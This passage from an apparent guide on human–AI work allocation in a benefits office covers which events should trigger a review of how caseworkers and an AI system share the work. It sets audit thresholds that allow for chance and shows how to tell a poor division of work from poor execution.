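### What should trigger a revision

The office can extend its list of events that prompt a review of the AI system's instructions to include events that prompt a review of how work is divided between caseworkers and the system. An annual review would be too slow for software that changes every few months, but revising the division whenever a metric changes would leave caseworkers unsure what their job is.

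| Trigger | Example | What to examine |
|---|---|---|
| New software | The vendor releases a new version of the AI system | The system's accuracy and confidence on each type of file |
| New rules | A court changes how the office must count seasonal income | The list of functions and the system's instructions |
| Different cases | Unusual files rise from 200 to 350 a day | Sorting and workload |
| Changed abilities | Caseworkers' unaided accuracy falls below 85% | Practice and training, then the assignment |
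| A serious failure | Thirty wrong refusals have the same cause | The system's permissions and the checks |
| Workarounds | Caseworkers recalculate every income by hand | What they know that the designers missed |

The third example would be urgent. At 12 minutes each, 350 unusual files take 70 hours, which is all the time ten caseworkers have in a day, so nobody would have time to check anything.

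Triggers that depend on error rates also have to allow for chance. Suppose the office audits 100 of the system's routine decisions each week. At 94% accuracy it should expect six errors on average, but it will find nine or more about one week in seven even if nothing has changed. If it waits for 12 or more, it will have a false alarm only about once in 60 weeks. But if accuracy falls to 88%, it will find that many errors in only about half of the weeks. The office could use nine errors as a reason to audit more files and 12 as a reason to review the split.

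### A bad split or a badly run one?

When results are disappointing, the manager has to decide whether to change who does what or to improve how people and the system do their current tasks. Comparing the results with what the allocation should have achieved helps locate the problem.

With perfect sorting, the office expected 928 correct decisions out of 1,000. Suppose it gets 907. An audit shows that 50 unusual files a day go to the AI system by mistake. The system is 18 percentage points less accurate than caseworkers on those files, which accounts for nine of the 21 missing correct decisions. Caseworkers decide the other 150 unusual files and get 80% of them right instead of the expected 88%, which accounts for the remaining 12.

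The sorting errors are a fault in how the office runs the split, and sending more doubtful files to caseworkers would correct many of them. The caseworkers may be less accurate because they are short of time, never hear which of their decisions were overturned on appeal, or have lost skill. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, offer a framework of conditions that help a team of people and AI outperform either alone. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the conditions include who is on the team, whether its members' trust is well calibrated, and whether they share an understanding of the work. An office could divide the work well and still lack calibrated trust or a shared understanding.

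Simulation can separate the two kinds of problem before anyone changes the real office. The simplest agent in Johnson's framework performs every action on time and never gets overloaded. If an allocation fails even with such agents, better training won't fix it, and the designer has to move functions, change the equipment or drop a requirement.

If the split works in such a simulation, the office should try the cheaper fixes first. It could give half the caseworkers 20 minutes for each unusual file and tell them the outcome of every appeal, while the other half continue as before. If the first group's accuracy returns to 88%, the assignment was sound and the office had allowed too little time or feedback. If it stays at 80% after a fair trial, the caseworkers can no longer do the work to the required standard, and the office has to retrain them or find another agent for those files.
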